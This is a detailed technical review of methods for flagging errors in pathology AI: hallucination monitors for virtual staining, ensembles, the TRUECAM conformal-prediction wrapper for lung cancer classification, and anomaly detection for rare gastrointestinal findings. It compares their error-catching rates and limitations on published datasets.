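NHP's score varied widely between designs. It was 69% for one that generated the ER stain but only 34% for one that generated CD8. The score also varied with the seed. For one design that generated Ki67, it averaged 48% across seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a developer who trains the same model twice may get one that NHP can monitor well and one that it can't.

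Pruning contributed most to the result. Without it, the average score fell from 52.4% to 40.1%, though the effect varied widely between designs. Pruning raised the score from 21% to 49% in one prostate design, but by less than a point in one CD3 design. Ignoring the size of the features lowered the average score by about five points.

The group also added faults such as noise, blur, pen marks and air bubbles to the test images. NHP's average fell only to 49.6%, which supports the claim that it can track stain quality when the input is unusual. Its ranking worsened further on inputs that the group had manipulated to cause errors, but stayed well above chance.

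The bottom three rows of the table show checkers that reuse parts of the staining model's adversarial training. The simplest uses the discriminator's output. Oh and colleagues point out that, even at its best, this can catch only images that look wrong.

The other two translate the virtual stain back into the original kind of image and measure how much the result differs from the original. They need a CycleGAN, which trains one network for each direction. Its training penalises any difference between the original and the returned image, so the two can match even when the virtual stain is wrong.

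These round-trip detectors test the principle behind AQuA. The Illinois group cites AQuA's preprint, *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (2024), as recent work based on the same principle. AQuA uses trained classifiers to interpret several round trips, while the detectors in the table make one trip and use the raw difference as the score. Their failure suggests that the raw difference is a poor guide, but AQuA's classifiers may still extract something useful from it.

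### Why ten models can agree on a wrong image

To use an ensemble, a developer trains the same staining model several times from different seeds and looks for tiles on which the copies disagree. Oh and colleagues suggest that this works less well than expected because the copies "hallucinate alike". If they all add the same false structure, the developer can't detect it by comparing them.

This is an interpretation of the scores, not a measurement of shared errors. An ensemble's HRP also falls if its members disagree about tiles they stained acceptably. The rise from 13.3% with four members to 42.4% with ten is also hard to explain by shared hallucinations alone. Adding members averages out random noise but doesn't correct an error that every member makes, so much of the smaller ensemble's weakness was probably noise.

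Signs of both problems appeared in a separate experiment. In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of ten models for each of six designs. The models turned H&E images of mouse liver into images of Sirius Red, a stain that reveals scarring by showing collagen. Five of the designs used adversarial training, and the sixth was a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step.

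Siddiqui and colleagues write that "a model can be confidently wrong". The diffusion models, for example, agreed with each other most, with a median disagreement of 23 on the researchers' scale, against 38 to 41 for the other designs. Yet the diffusion model chosen for the ensemble had the largest collagen error of the six, averaging 5.1 percentage points of the tissue area.

A design called MUNIT had the opposite problem. Its members disagreed most, but Siddiqui and colleagues say they differed in shade and all found the same collagen. A pathologist would not care about a difference in shade, so a checker that flagged it would raise a false alarm.

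Ensemble disagreement had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.66 with the round-trip error on each tile for the five adversarial designs, and −0.03, effectively zero, for the diffusion model. The researchers used round-trip error because they had no exactly matching chemical stain for comparison. In the Illinois test, round-trip error was a very poor indicator of stain quality. The correlations therefore show that the two measures are partly related for the adversarial designs, but both may be poor guides to real mistakes.

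Training on matched image pairs might help. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an earlier ensemble for virtually staining cells that was trained this way, and the disagreement among its members had a correlation of about 0.83 with the actual error. Matched pairs provide one right answer for each image, so the members are less likely to produce the same wrong one.

The ensemble also takes more computing time. The Illinois group reports that one staining model took more than three hours to train on a graphics processor and about three seconds to stain 100 tiles. An ensemble of ten would multiply both times by about ten. NHP took 97 seconds to tune on an ordinary processor and added less than a millisecond per 100 tiles.

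### What HRP counts as an error

HRP can be no more reliable than the three standard measures that the Illinois group uses to compare each virtual stain with the chemical one. Two compare pixels and local structure, and the third compares features extracted by a general image network. All three could miss a clinically important change.

The mouse liver study suggests that similarity scores can miss large errors in collagen measurement. Two versions of CycleGAN that differed only in size had almost the same structural similarity to the real stain, 0.334 for the medium version and 0.342 for the large one. But the collagen area was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points with the medium version and 8.5 with the large one. A laboratory choosing by similarity would have slightly favored the large version, despite its roughly tenfold greater error. The figures come from only five mice, and the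 two stains were on separate sections that did not match exactly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Expert opinion also matched the collagen error more closely than it matched the similarity scores. Three readers, two of them clinical liver experts, rated tiles from the versions with the lowest and highest collagen error among 54 versions of the model. All three found the collagen plausible in the lowest-error version and implausible in the highest-error one, although the similarity scores placed the two much closer together. Readers could easily disagree about less extreme versions.

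NHP's breast results are also weakened because the chemical stains in that dataset, MIST, come from a neighbouring section of tissue, so even a perfect virtual stain would differ from its reference. Some tiles will look like hallucinations only because the sections don't line up. NHP averaged 58% on the four breast tasks and 44% on the three with properly matched images. Part of its advantage on breast tissue could come from predicting where sections match badly.

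Errors also depend on the type of tissue. *UNIStainNet* (2026) presents a staining model and examines its failures on MIST, counting a tile as failed if its distribution of brown dye, which marks the protein, differed too much from the real one. Only 2.1% of tiles with invasive carcinoma failed, compared with 11.6% with dead tissue and 25.9% with fat. On a second breast dataset with worse alignment, the rates were 12.5% for invasive carcinoma, 44.4% for dead tissue and 27.6% for fat.

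This is good news about the staining model, since the tumour matters most, but it makes a checker's overall score harder to interpret. A checker could rank tiles fairly well just by putting fat and dead tissue at the top of its list, without finding any of the errors in carcinoma. To rule this out for NHP, the Illinois group would need to calculate HRP separately for the tumour tiles.

### What a laboratory needs to run NHP

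NHP needs both access to the staining model's internal features and chemical stains for the calibration tiles. In most of the group's tests, 100 to 200 tiles were enough, and fewer than 50 remained in the bank after pruning. The prostate task needed about 1,000 calibration tiles.

A hospital without access to the staining model's internal features could try a checker based on an outside model. *UNIStainNet* reports that a simple classifier could predict staining failures from the features of UNI, a foundation model for pathology. Given a failed tile and a successful one, the classifier would rank the failed tile as more doubtful 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the stain. UNI also guides the staining model, so this check is not fully independent. And because failures differ so much between fat and tumour, much of the classifier's success may come from recognising the tissue type.

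An outside model could detect some things that NHP cannot. If a staining model never learned to distinguish two kinds of cell, its features for them may be almost identical, and NHP would give both the same score, whereas an outside model might have learned the difference.

NHP also gives only one score for each tile, so it can flag a tile for checking but can't show the pathologist where in the tile to look. The Illinois group says that tiny deposits of metastatic cancer need finer detail, and suggests that NHP could score separate areas within a tile. Ensembles produce a map of disagreement, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that the map didn't reliably show where the error was within a tile for any of their six designs.

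### Better staining models can be harder to check

A hospital choosing between staining models would prefer the one that hallucinates least. Oh and colleagues tested whether that model is also the easiest to monitor. For each task, they ranked the 20 models by average image quality and by HRP, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

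τ was −0.54 for CD3 and −0.63 for ER. In both cases, NHP tended to rank errors less accurately for models that produced better images, and no model was in the top five for both image quality and error ranking. The relationship varied considerably between tasks, so it does not hold in general.

The design of the models may explain part of this trade-off. Each group of 20 contained ten models of one design and ten of another. If every model of one design stained better but was harder to check than every model of the other, τ would be about −0.53 even without any pattern within a design. The hospital would still face the same trade-off, but it would come from the choice of design rather than from good staining itself. The trade-off may also arise because a good model's remaining errors are subtler.

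The mouse liver study suggests something similar. An ensemble of a design called DCLGAN gave the most informative warnings, although DCLGAN's collagen error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the version of CycleGAN with the lowest collagen error. This evidence is weaker because the researchers judged the warnings against round-trip error.

In a hypothetical example, model A stains 50 of 1,000 tiles badly and its monitor catches 10 of them. Model B stains 60 badly and its monitor catches 45. Model A makes fewer errors, but 40 of them reach the pathologist unflagged, compared with 15 from model B. As Oh and colleagues note, papers on virtual staining report only average image quality, and a hospital would choose model A on that basis.

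## TRUECAM, a wrapper that withholds doubtful cancer classifications

AQuA and NHP check images that an AI model has generated. TRUECAM works at a later step, where a model reads a whole-slide image and names the type of cancer. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it as a wrapper, a set of parts that a developer adds to a diagnostic model so that the model can defer doubtful cases. The researchers, based in Hong Kong and at Vanderbilt, posted a preprint under the same title in January 2025, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version in June 2026.

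Researchers tested TRUECAM mainly on telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer. The type helps doctors choose a treatment. Of 89 patients in one test, a model without the wrapper got 14 wrong. With the wrapper set to a 5% error target, it got fewer than four wrong and deferred about 15.

### Measuring distance from familiar tissue

A standard classifier can choose only among the categories it has learned. In Vanderbilt Health's example, a network trained on African mammals may confidently call a South American jaguar a leopard. A lung cancer classifier given healthy tissue has the same problem, because both of its possible answers are cancers.

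The classifier's internal features can hide the difference. Training rewards a network for separating the known categories and nothing else, so an unfamiliar tile can end up with nearly the same features as a familiar one. The first part of TRUECAM, a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), is meant to prevent this. It caps how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs, with the aim of keeping distances between features roughly in line with distances between tiles:

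L₁ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here x₁ and x₂ are two tiles, h(x) is a tile's list of features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The left inequality keeps the features of very different tiles apart, and the right inequality stops a trivial change in a tile from moving its features far. Limiting how much a layer can stretch distances guarantees only the right inequality, because the layer could still give two very different tiles nearly the same features. Developers still have to test whether the features of unfamiliar tissue differ clearly from those of familiar tissue.

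SNGP also replaces the model's output layer with one that gives an uncertainty along with the probability of each cancer type. The uncertainty is higher the farther a tile's features are from those of the training tiles. SNGP needs only one pass through the network, whereas the study's comparison method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs each tile through a randomly altered network five times.

### Removing ambiguous tiles

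Much of the tissue on a cancer slide is not cancerous. Developers usually have one diagnosis per slide and give it to every tile, so a tile of normal lung from an adenocarcinoma slide is labeled adenocarcinoma in the training data.

To find such tiles, Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their features. One cluster came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides and another mostly from squamous cell slides, while the third was mixed. They measured the mixture by its entropy,

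H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the cluster's tiles that carry diagnosis j. An even split between two diagnoses gives 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. The researchers discarded the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of all training tiles, and trained the model again on the rest. When a new slide arrives, TRUECAM drops any tile that falls in the same cluster.

Accuracy rose after this step, but it fell when the researchers removed the same number of tiles at random. A pathologist who had not seen the model's output examined two slides, one of each cancer type. The discarded tiles showed inflamed lung without cancer, connective tissue and dead tissue. The model had classified both slides correctly, so this check can't show whether it sometimes discards tissue that would have corrected a mistake.

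### What the wrapper shares with the model

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Inception-v3, an older image network. They trained it from scratch with the new output layer, then trained it again without the ambiguous tiles. The result is a different classifier rather than the original model inside a wrapper, and it may disagree with the original even on cases where both have low uncertainty.

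TRUECAM keeps more of the original model when that model uses a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled slides. The researchers left two foundation models, UNI and CONCH, unchanged and trained a new, smaller classifier on each one's features. Another small classifier used the same features to score each tile for ambiguity.

TRUECAM is therefore only a limited second check, because it derives its own measure of doubt from the same features as the diagnosis. Like NHP, it can't detect tissue differences that those features don't capture, and other diagnostic models built on the same foundation model may miss them too.

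The last part, conformal prediction, needs no retraining. It uses the model's output probabilities and a set of slides with known diagnoses. A hospital could add it to a closed commercial product if the product shows its probabilities.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses. TRUECAM reports the cancer type if the set contains only one and defers if it contains both.

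The hospital first collects calibration slides, which have known diagnoses and were not used to train the model. Each slide gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The score is 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 0.8 if it was 20%.

With 99 calibration slides and a 5% error target, the hospital sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 95th as its threshold, q. To see why, add the score that a new slide would get for its true diagnosis, which makes 100 scores. If the new slide comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is at or below q when it takes one of the lowest 95, so the chance is 95%. For n calibration slides and an error target α, the threshold is the score at place

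k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The new slide's true diagnosis is unknown, so TRUECAM checks both possible diagnoses. It includes a diagnosis in the set if 1 minus its probability is no more than q. With q at 0.7, any diagnosis with a probability of at least 30% is included. A slide at 80% adenocarcinoma and 20% squamous gets one diagnosis, while a slide at 60% and 40% gets both and goes to a pathologist.

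A very accurate model can produce a set with no diagnosis. If q were 0.4, a diagnosis would need a probability of 60%, and a slide with probabilities of 55% and 45% would get neither. TITAN, another foundation model in the study, produced empty sets because its error rate was already below 5% without the wrapper. A laboratory with such a model should choose a stricter target, or it will withhold answers to meet a target that the model already meets without the wrapper.

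### The guarantee and its limits

The chance that the set contains the true diagnosis lies within narrow limits:

1 − α ≤ P(true diagnosis in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied. With 99 calibration slides and a 5% target, the chance is between 95% and 96%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because a bad model gets a higher threshold and defers more often. It requires new slides to resemble the calibration slides, as if all the slides had been mixed together and split at random. A new scanner, a different staining routine or a change in the patients can break this condition.

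The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 100 patients. With a set of that size and a 5% target, the true error rate will usually fall between 1.6% and 9.9%, depending on which patients the hospital chose. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%. For a 1% target, 100 patients are barely enough, because the threshold is then the highest score in the set, which comes from one patient.

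For the main tests, the researchers trained 20 models and randomly reassigned patients between the calibration and test sets 500 times for each. The average error was close to the target, as expected from the mathematics. A hospital would calibrate only once, so its error might be noticeably higher or lower.

The 5% is a share of all slides, including those that TRUECAM defers. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 slides and TRUECAM gives 300 of them both diagnoses. Those 300 can't count as errors, because one of the two diagnoses must be correct. The 50 expected errors therefore all fall among the other 700 slides, so a single diagnosis would be wrong about 7.1% of the time, or one time in 14 instead of one in 20.

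The errors can also fall mainly on one disease. Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong supplied 2,645 adenocarcinoma slides and 478 squamous cell slides for the study. A 5% error target would allow 156 errors across these slides. If all of them were on squamous cell slides, the model would misclassify about a third of that group and still meet the guarantee. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each diagnosis separately.

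### Results on the two American collections

The main data were 941 slides, one per patient, from TCGA, the public collection that Huang and colleagues also used to test AQuA. The preprint gives the following results for test groups of 89 patients. They are averages over the repeated divisions of the data, so some patient counts are not whole numbers.

| Model and error target | Right | Deferred | Wrong | Wrong among answers given |
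|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 alone | 75.0 | 0 | 14.0 | 15.7% |
| Inception-v3 with conformal prediction only, 5% | 53.6 | 31.7 | 3.7 | 6.5% |
| Inception-v3 with TRUECAM, 5% | 70.7 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 5.1% |
| Inception-v3 with TRUECAM, 1% | 32.0 | 56.3 | 0.7 | 2.1% |
| UNI alone | 82.9 | 0 | 6.1 | 6.9% |
| UNI with conformal prediction only, 5% | 78.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.4% |
| UNI with TRUECAM, 5% | 79.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 4.3% |

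Conformal prediction keeps the number of wrong answers about the same in all the 5% rows, so a better model defers fewer patients. For Inception-v3, the other two parts of TRUECAM cut deferrals by more than half. For UNI, they prevented about one deferral in 89 patients. A developer with a modern foundation model could therefore get most of the benefit from conformal prediction alone, at least for this task.

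The fall from 14 errors to fewer than four also has two causes, higher accuracy before deferral and the deferral itself. Inception-v3 classified 84.3% of patients correctly. The new output layer raised this to 87.5%, and removing ambiguous tiles raised it to about 90%, which leaves about nine errors in 89 patients. Deferral then caught about five of the nine (a catch rate a little under 60%) but also withheld nine or ten correct answers (a false-alarm rate of about 12%).

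A harder test used 1,306 slides from 416 patients in the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), a second American collection. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception-v3 only on TCGA. Its accuracy on CPTAC was about 72% without the wrapper and 88% with TRUECAM's first two parts, according to the preprint's charts.

They then used 100 CPTAC patients to set a new threshold and tested on the other 316. At the 5% target, TRUECAM classified 202.8 patients correctly, misclassified 13.7 and deferred 99.5 (31%, compared with 16% on TCGA). Of the classifications it gave, 6.3% were wrong. By the same reasoning as before, it caught roughly 64% of the retrained model's errors, with a false-alarm rate of about 27%.

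With a 1% target on CPTAC, TRUECAM deferred 122 more patients and gave about nine fewer wrong answers. In total it deferred 70% of patients, and 4.6% of its remaining answers were wrong. A laboratory could easily decide that the system was not worth running.

The guarantee on CPTAC depended on data from the 100 local patients. A hospital that installed the model with the TCGA threshold would have no assurance about the model's error rate.

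### Detecting out-of-scope slides

Conformal prediction does not protect against a slide that shows neither cancer type. A laboratory might submit such slides by mistake, so Zhang and colleagues tested TRUECAM on 218 slides of non-cancerous lung tissue collected from patients with lung cancer. They scored each slide by its uncertainty or by how far its tile probabilities fell short of certainty, and used whichever measure worked better for the model.

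Given one normal slide and one cancer slide, the Inception-v3 version ranked the normal one as more out of scope 96.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the UNI version and 99.3% for the CONCH version. When set to catch 98% of normal slides, the Inception-v3 version also rejected 13.1% of cancer slides. If 20 of 1,000 slides were normal and the rest showed cancer, this would produce about 20 correct alarms and 128 false ones.

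Without this filter, when half the slides were normal and half were cancer, only 47.7% of the sets contained the true diagnosis, because no set could be right for a normal slide and about 95% were right for cancer slides. The paper describes the remaining 52.3% as incorrect classifications. This may overstate the danger, because a normal slide that got both cancer types counts as an error even though it would have gone to a pathologist.

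With the filter catching 98% of normal slides, the share of correct sets rose to 93.1%, still short of the 95% target. TRUECAM reaches the target with conformal risk control, which sets a more cautious threshold to compensate for out-of-scope slides that pass the filter. If 2% of the slides that pass are normal, they use up two points of the 5% error allowance, so TRUECAM must defer more of the real cancers to keep its other errors within the remaining three. The adjustment depends on calibration data with a mix of out-of-scope slides similar to the hospital's, which the hospital may not know.

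The preprint tested the filter on different material, 698 slides of cancers from the bladder, adrenal gland, eye and uterus. To catch 99% of the patients with these cancers, the filter also had to reject 39% of the patients with lung cancer. Most of the slides showed bladder cancers, which can look very much like poorly differentiated lung cancer. A false-alarm rate measured on healthy tissue is therefore a poor guide to the rate a laboratory would need to accept to catch an unexpected cancer.

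### The Hong Kong cases and other cancers

The 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong add evidence from another continent and a working hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained new models on 65% of the data, used 15% for validation, and kept 20% for calibration and testing. The result shows that the method can work on Hong Kong slides, but it doesn't show whether a model trained in the United States would work on them.

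TRUECAM substantially improved Inception-v3 on this collection while using 38% fewer tiles. With foundation models, it did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two cancer types. This is sensible because 85% of the slides are adenocarcinoma. But these comparisons test the retrained classifier, not its decisions to defer.

The same applies to five other collections, with 14,932 slides of brain, breast, kidney and other cancers. For models built on foundation models, TRUECAM did better in 65 of 80 comparisons and lowered the balanced error rate by an average of 6.8% in relative terms, equivalent to going from 100 errors to about 93. For Inception-v3, the average reduction was 21.6%.

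### Differences by sex and race

An average error rate can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Compared with plain Inception-v3, the first two parts of TRUECAM reduced the gap between racial groups by 38.1% on TCGA and 78.3% on CPTAC.

The TRUECAM study also compared the average number of diagnoses per set across demographic groups, since a group with larger sets gets more deferrals. At a 10% error target, TRUECAM reduced the gap between racial groups by 42.2% on TCGA and 27.4% on CPTAC, compared with conformal prediction on plain Inception-v3. For sex, the reductions were 51.6% and 73.0%. With UNI and CONCH, the gaps were smaller or similar in most comparisons but not all.

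The groups are too crude to support a strong claim about race. TCGA had 678 white patients, 98 in a group called "Others" and 165 with no recorded race. Only about 20 of the "Others" would be among the 189 patients available for each evaluation, so one more error would lower that group's accuracy by five points. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to each group separately, because TRUECAM sets one threshold for everyone.

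### The 2022 prostate study

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) had already applied conformal prediction to pathology in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, using prostate biopsies from STHLM3, a Swedish screening trial. They used 6,951 biopsies to train ensembles of image networks and 837 to calibrate the threshold, then tested the system on 3,059 others. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they calibrated each diagnosis separately.

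The baseline test used 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. Without conformal prediction, the AI made 14 errors, calling ten cancers benign and four benign biopsies cancer. With conformal prediction at an error target of 0.1%, it made one error, a missed cancer, and flagged 175 biopsies (22%). It therefore flagged roughly 93% of the original errors and about 21% of the correct classifications.

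Olsson and colleagues' calibration set was too small to guarantee an error rate of 0.1%. With n calibration biopsies, the lowest error rate conformal prediction can guarantee without deferring every case is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% target needs at least 999 biopsies. They had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, so the lowest error rate they could guarantee for cancers was 1 in 367.

Grading the cancers was much harder. The AI alone gave the wrong grade, on a scale of one to five, to 117 of 354 cancers. With a 20% error target, conformal prediction cut the errors to 62, but it gave a single correct grade to only 132 cancers, down from 237 for the AI alone. Most of the rest got several possible grades, typically two. This may fairly reflect the task, since expert pathologists also disagree about grades. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the AI's sets of possible grades included 83%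 of the specialists' individual votes.

Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including harmless changes that resemble cancer. The AI alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction, it made three, mainly because it flagged 143 of the biopsies (80%) instead of classifying them.

### New scanners and confident errors

The prostate study also shows when the guarantee fails. Olsson and colleagues trained the AI on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another. The error rate exceeded the target at every setting. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other hospitals, where both the laboratory and the scanner differed.

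A hospital can detect such a change by comparing the AI's predictions on new slides with those on the calibration slides. Olsson and colleagues estimated that their statistical test needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner and 10 to 12 to detect a new hospital. The alarm would apply to the whole installation, and the laboratory would have to recalibrate or retrain the AI before relying on its answers again.

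Zhang and colleagues propose rejecting the least familiar slides before the model classifies them. On CPTAC, they used a threshold that would reject a fifth of in-scope slides. The preprint's charts show accuracy rising from about 88% to 93% on the remaining slides. The researchers say they don't know what caused the drop between the two collections. Bradley Malin, one of the senior researchers, told Vanderbilt Health that staining methods and tissue artefacts can lead a model "to arrive confidently at a mistaken conclusion."

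Like staining models, classifiers make mistakes on familiar-looking tissue. A squamous tumour whose features resemble those of many adenocarcinomas would get a confident wrong answer, and none of TRUECAM's three parts would flag it. In the prostate study, the AI confidently labelled two of six samples of Cowper's glands, which are normal, as cancer. Conformal prediction limits how often such errors happen on average, but it can't identify them.

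PolyU (2026) quotes Xiaoge Zhang, who led the work, as saying that TRUECAM can "help handle clear-cut cases" while pathologists review the uncertain ones. With Inception-v3, about one in 20 of the clear-cut cases was misclassified on TCGA and one in 16 on CPTAC. If pathologists gave these cases less attention, they might miss the errors. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested TRUECAM with pathologists in a clinical workflow, and they call for prospective studies.

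They also suggest that pathologists label the flagged slides so that developers can improve the model and its calibration. Those labels would help with cases the model already finds doubtful but would not include its confident errors, and a calibration set of mostly flagged slides would no longer resemble the slides the hospital usually handles. To find the confident errors, the hospital would also need pathologists to read a random sample of the accepted slides without seeing the AI's answer. If 5% of accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about ten errors.

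## Detecting diseases the diagnostic model was never taught

Like the lung cancer classifier in TRUECAM, a model trained only on common diagnoses has to label a rare disease as one of them. Adding labels helps only up to a point, because many diseases are too rare to supply enough training slides. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues studied this problem in stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024). The ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and the other 10% included 56 diseases, many of them cancers.

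Researchers in Berlin and Munich built an anomaly detector, which learns what common biopsies look like and flags slides that look different. It can't name the disease, but it doesn't need to be trained on examples of it. On stomach biopsies, it could catch 95% of the rare findings if the laboratory accepted false alarms on about 27% of the common ones, but it had more difficulty with colon biopsies.

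### Learning what is common

Anomaly detectors usually train on normal data alone. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* notes that this suits problems where anomalies are rare or take unknown forms. Dippel and colleagues counted common diseases such as chronic gastritis as "normal", because an ordinary classifier can learn to recognise them.

According to their preprint, the group collected 1,973 slides with common findings from the Charité hospital in Berlin, 961 from the stomach and 1,012 from the colon. They also collected 2,901 slides from other organs, including prostate, kidney, liver and lung. They trained a small image network for the stomach detector to distinguish tiles with common stomach findings from tiles of other organs, and did the same for the colon. The training slides included no rare stomach or colon diseases.

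In a technique called outlier exposure, the network is trained to distinguish stomach tissue from tissue of other organs, such as the kidney or liver. To do this, it has to learn what is typical of stomach tissue. A stomach tumour lacks some of those features, so the network tends to classify it with the other organs. The researchers removed tiles from the other organs that looked too similar to stomach tiles, because muscle and connective tissue occur in both.

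The choice of comparison images strongly affects performance. With everyday photographs instead of images of other organs, the colon detector did barely better than chance, because telling a photograph from a tissue slide is so easy that the network learned nothing useful about tissue. The detector improved substantially with cancer slides from TCGA, but it was best with the Charité slides, which came from the same laboratory and covered more kinds of tissue. About 100 common slides per organ gave nearly the same performance as the full set, which made collecting them easier.

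For a new slide, the network gives each tile a probability of being anomalous. The slide's score is the average over the 10% of tiles with the highest probabilities:

S = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

The number m is a tenth of the number of tiles, and a₁ to aₘ are the m highest tile scores. Suppose a biopsy has 200 tiles, so m is 20. If a tumour fills 20 tiles that each score 0.9, the slide scores 0.9. If it fills only three such tiles and the next 17 score 0.1, the slide scores 0.22. Averaging stops one odd tile from setting off an alarm, but it can hide a very small tumour. A heat map of the tile scores shows the pathologist where to look.

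### Rare findings in the stomach and colon

The main test added 200 Charité slides with rare findings, 100 from the stomach and 100 from the colon. Given one rare slide and one common slide, the detector ranked the rare one as more anomalous 95.0% of the time for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. A simpler version did almost as well, with 95.0% and 89.8%. It used an existing foundation model to measure how far a tile's features were from those of the nearest common tiles.

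Cancers were the easiest group to detect. In the stomach, the 60 malignant slides covered 19 diagnoses, including lymphomas, neuroendocrine tumours, a sarcoma, and metastases from melanoma and breast cancer. Dippel and colleagues expect the detector to find any kind of cancer in these organs, including kinds they didn't test. The range of tumours makes this plausible, but nine of the 19 diagnoses had only one slide each. In the colon, 23 of the 31 malignant slides were ordinary colorectal adenocarcinoma. This cancer is uncommon among routine biopsies but common enough elsewhere for a developer to train a classifier on it, so the colon test provides much less evidence about truly rare cancers.

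The detector failed to recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration of the colon lining, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface. Pathologists usually need a special stain to see this infection. The detector also had difficulty with collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two subtle kinds of inflammation. Some changes, such as a disturbed arrangement of the glands across the colon lining, are hard to see in any single tile.

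The researchers report the share of biopsies the detector could clear at three catch rates. Their discussion implies that these are shares of the biopsies with common findings, so the rest of those biopsies are false alarms. The table applies the rates to 1,000 biopsies, 100 of them with rare findings.

| Biopsies | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Rare findings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
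| Stomach | 100% | 63.8% | 0 | 574 |
| Stomach | 99% | 48.1% | 1 | 433 |
| Stomach | 95% | 27.1% | 5 | 244 |
| Colon | 100% | 95.8% | 0 | 862 |
| Colon | 99% | 95.0% | 1 | 855 |
| Colon | 95% | 61.8% | 5 | 556 |
| Colon, without the two unrecognised conditions | 100% | 77.7% | 0 | 699 |
| Colon, without the two unrecognised conditions | 99% | 50.5% | 1 | 455 |
| Colon, without the two unrecognised conditions | 95% | 14.8% | 5 | 133 |

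If set to catch 95% of rare findings, the stomach detector would flag 339 biopsies, of which 28% would have a rare finding. A laboratory could use these flags to decide which cases a pathologist reads first, but the false alarms would be a burden if each one needed extra work.

The colon figures depend heavily on six slides of unrecognised conditions, three of pseudomelanosis and three of spirochaetosis. Without them, false alarms at a 95% catch rate fall from 556 to 133. Leaving out pseudomelanosis is reasonable because the condition is harmless. Spirochaetosis, however, is an infection, and the detector will probably miss it if a laboratory sets the threshold without those slides.

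The catch rates are probably optimistic, because the group chose each threshold on the same slides it used to measure the result. A new set of rare cases would almost certainly include some that score lower than any in the first set. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a system that caught 100 out of 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. The rare slides also weren't a simple sample of daily work, since 74 of the 200 came from archives going back to 2000.

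### A second hospital

The group also tested the detector, without retraining it, on 349 slides from LMU Munich that were digitized on a different scanner. It ranked the rare slide above the common one 94.5% of the time for the stomach and 85.9% for the colon. The stomach result is encouraging, since pathology models often perform worse on slides from new scanners. The colon slides included 12 with collagenous colitis, one of the subtle conditions, which may account for part of the drop.

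The Munich slides were somewhat easier than a hospital's unselected cases would be, because the researchers excluded slides with pronounced tears of a kind not seen in Berlin and matched the colon slides to the Berlin ones by severity of inflammation. They also reported only how well the detector ranked the slides. A hospital would need to know whether the Berlin threshold still gave a 95% catch rate in Munich, because a new scanner can raise or lower all the scores without changing their order.

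### Running the detector beside a classifier

Dippel and colleagues ran the detector alone. They propose combining it with a classifier for common findings but did not test the combination, so they did not measure how many of another model's errors the detector catches.

If a classifier is trained only on common findings and must always give a diagnosis, it gets every rare disease wrong. The share of rare disease cases that the detector flags is therefore also the share of those errors it catches. But the classifier will also confuse common findings with each other, for example by labeling a bacterial gastritis as normal. The detector is unlikely to flag that mistake, because it has learned to treat both findings as ordinary.

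Suppose the classifier misclassifies all 100 rare cases in a set of 1,000 stomach biopsies, along with 45 of the 900 common ones. At the 95% setting, the detector catches 95 of the rare cases. If it flags the other 45 errors at the same rate as correct answers, it catches about 12 of them. In total, it catches about 107 of the 145 errors, or 74%. The figure could be higher if the classifier tends to make mistakes on unusual-looking tissue, but confirming this would require testing both models on the same slides.

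The preprint does cite an experiment with a classifier. Dolezal and colleagues trained a model on the same two lung cancers as TRUECAM, added a measure of the model's uncertainty, and then gave it slides of other cancers. The uncertainty measure failed to flag 21.5% of these slides, which the model confidently assigned to one of the two lung cancers.

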